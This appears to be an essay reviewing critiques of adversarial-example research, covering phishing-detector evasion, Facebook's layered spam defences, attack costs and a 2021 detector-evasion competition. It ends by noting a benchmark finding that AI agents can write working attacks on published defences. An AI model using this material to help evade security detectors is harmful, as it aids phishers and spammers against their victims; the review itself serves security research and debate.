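In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to name realistic attackers, and later critics were more specific. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) objects that researchers usually attack a model on its own, although real models are parts of larger systems, and that they keep perturbations imperceptible, although real attackers don't have to. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the usual definition of robustness applies to deployed systems.

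The evidence on imperceptibility favours the critics. Blurred logos and wigs are easy to see. Phishers do have to keep a page convincing to a hurried victim, but they don't have to keep their changes small under a mathematical norm. In a dissertation on phishing detectors, Yuan points out that a page altered to fool the detector may not deceive people equally well.

The critics are also right that attackers rarely face a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers:

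1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, which also stops attackers from sending many queries in a short time.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting too fast.
4. The application layer classifies the content itself, for example as nudity or hate speech.

A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. Researchers mostly attack classifiers like those in the last layer. This description covers only one company's system, was written partly by an employee, and includes no measurement of how many spammers get through.

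The claim that real attackers don't use gradients has weaker support, because the only evidence for it is that no cases are known. For a case to become known, somebody would have to notice the attack and work out how the attacker made it, which the phishing study found almost impossible.

The critics' stronger argument is about cost. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common.

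#### A competition with real detectors

Apruzzese and colleagues support the cost argument with data from a 2021 competition. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a score for every submission. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with every page, and the organisers ranked these teams by the number of queries they made.

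The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and their knowledge of web pages, and finished on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone and used 608 queries, but finished on day 12. Query counts, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes, therefore leave out most of the human work.

The result supports the critics less than it first appears to. The winners had planned to train a surrogate but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries to win. The fourth-placed team evaded the detectors just as completely with 9,982 queries, apparently using an automated method that needed little human effort. Criminals are not ranked by query count, so they might prefer that method if the detector's owner did not notice it.

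#### What worst-case tests can reveal

Researchers who defend worst-case tests argue that the tests reveal weaknesses before criminals exploit them. The Cylance and Gmail results support the claim that the tests reveal weaknesses. Showing that they also prevent crimes is harder, because it would require knowing that criminals would otherwise have found the same faults.

Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file classifier, respond to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. An attacker could use fuzzing, which means trying many random variations and observing the result. Nasr and colleagues assume that such an attacker would run much the same search as they did, but would pick candidate changes at random instead of using the gradient. If so, the gradient lets a tester find more quickly what a patient attacker could also find.

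This is a good argument when the tester and the attacker can make the same changes. But a phishing detector that resists every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when the phisher removes the logo. The defender therefore learns little about the attacks in the phishing sample from worst-case tests of the wrong set of changes.

Another argument is that attackers can get access more easily than critics suppose. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) argues that real phishers probably know something, but not everything, about the detectors they face. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a study of mobile apps that use machine learning, which found that 41% did not protect their models at all.

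Ready-made tools also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes JINKUSU CAM, a program that swaps faces in live video. It is sold to criminals and is reportedly built on InsightFace, an existing face-analysis library. This shows that criminals will package published machine learning methods for sale, but the program makes convincing fakes and isn't known to use the target model's gradient.

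*AutoAdvExBench* found that AI agents can already write working attacks on some published defences. If they become good at building complete attack tools, they will reduce the cost that Berlin considered decisive. None of the criminal cases above involved such an agent.
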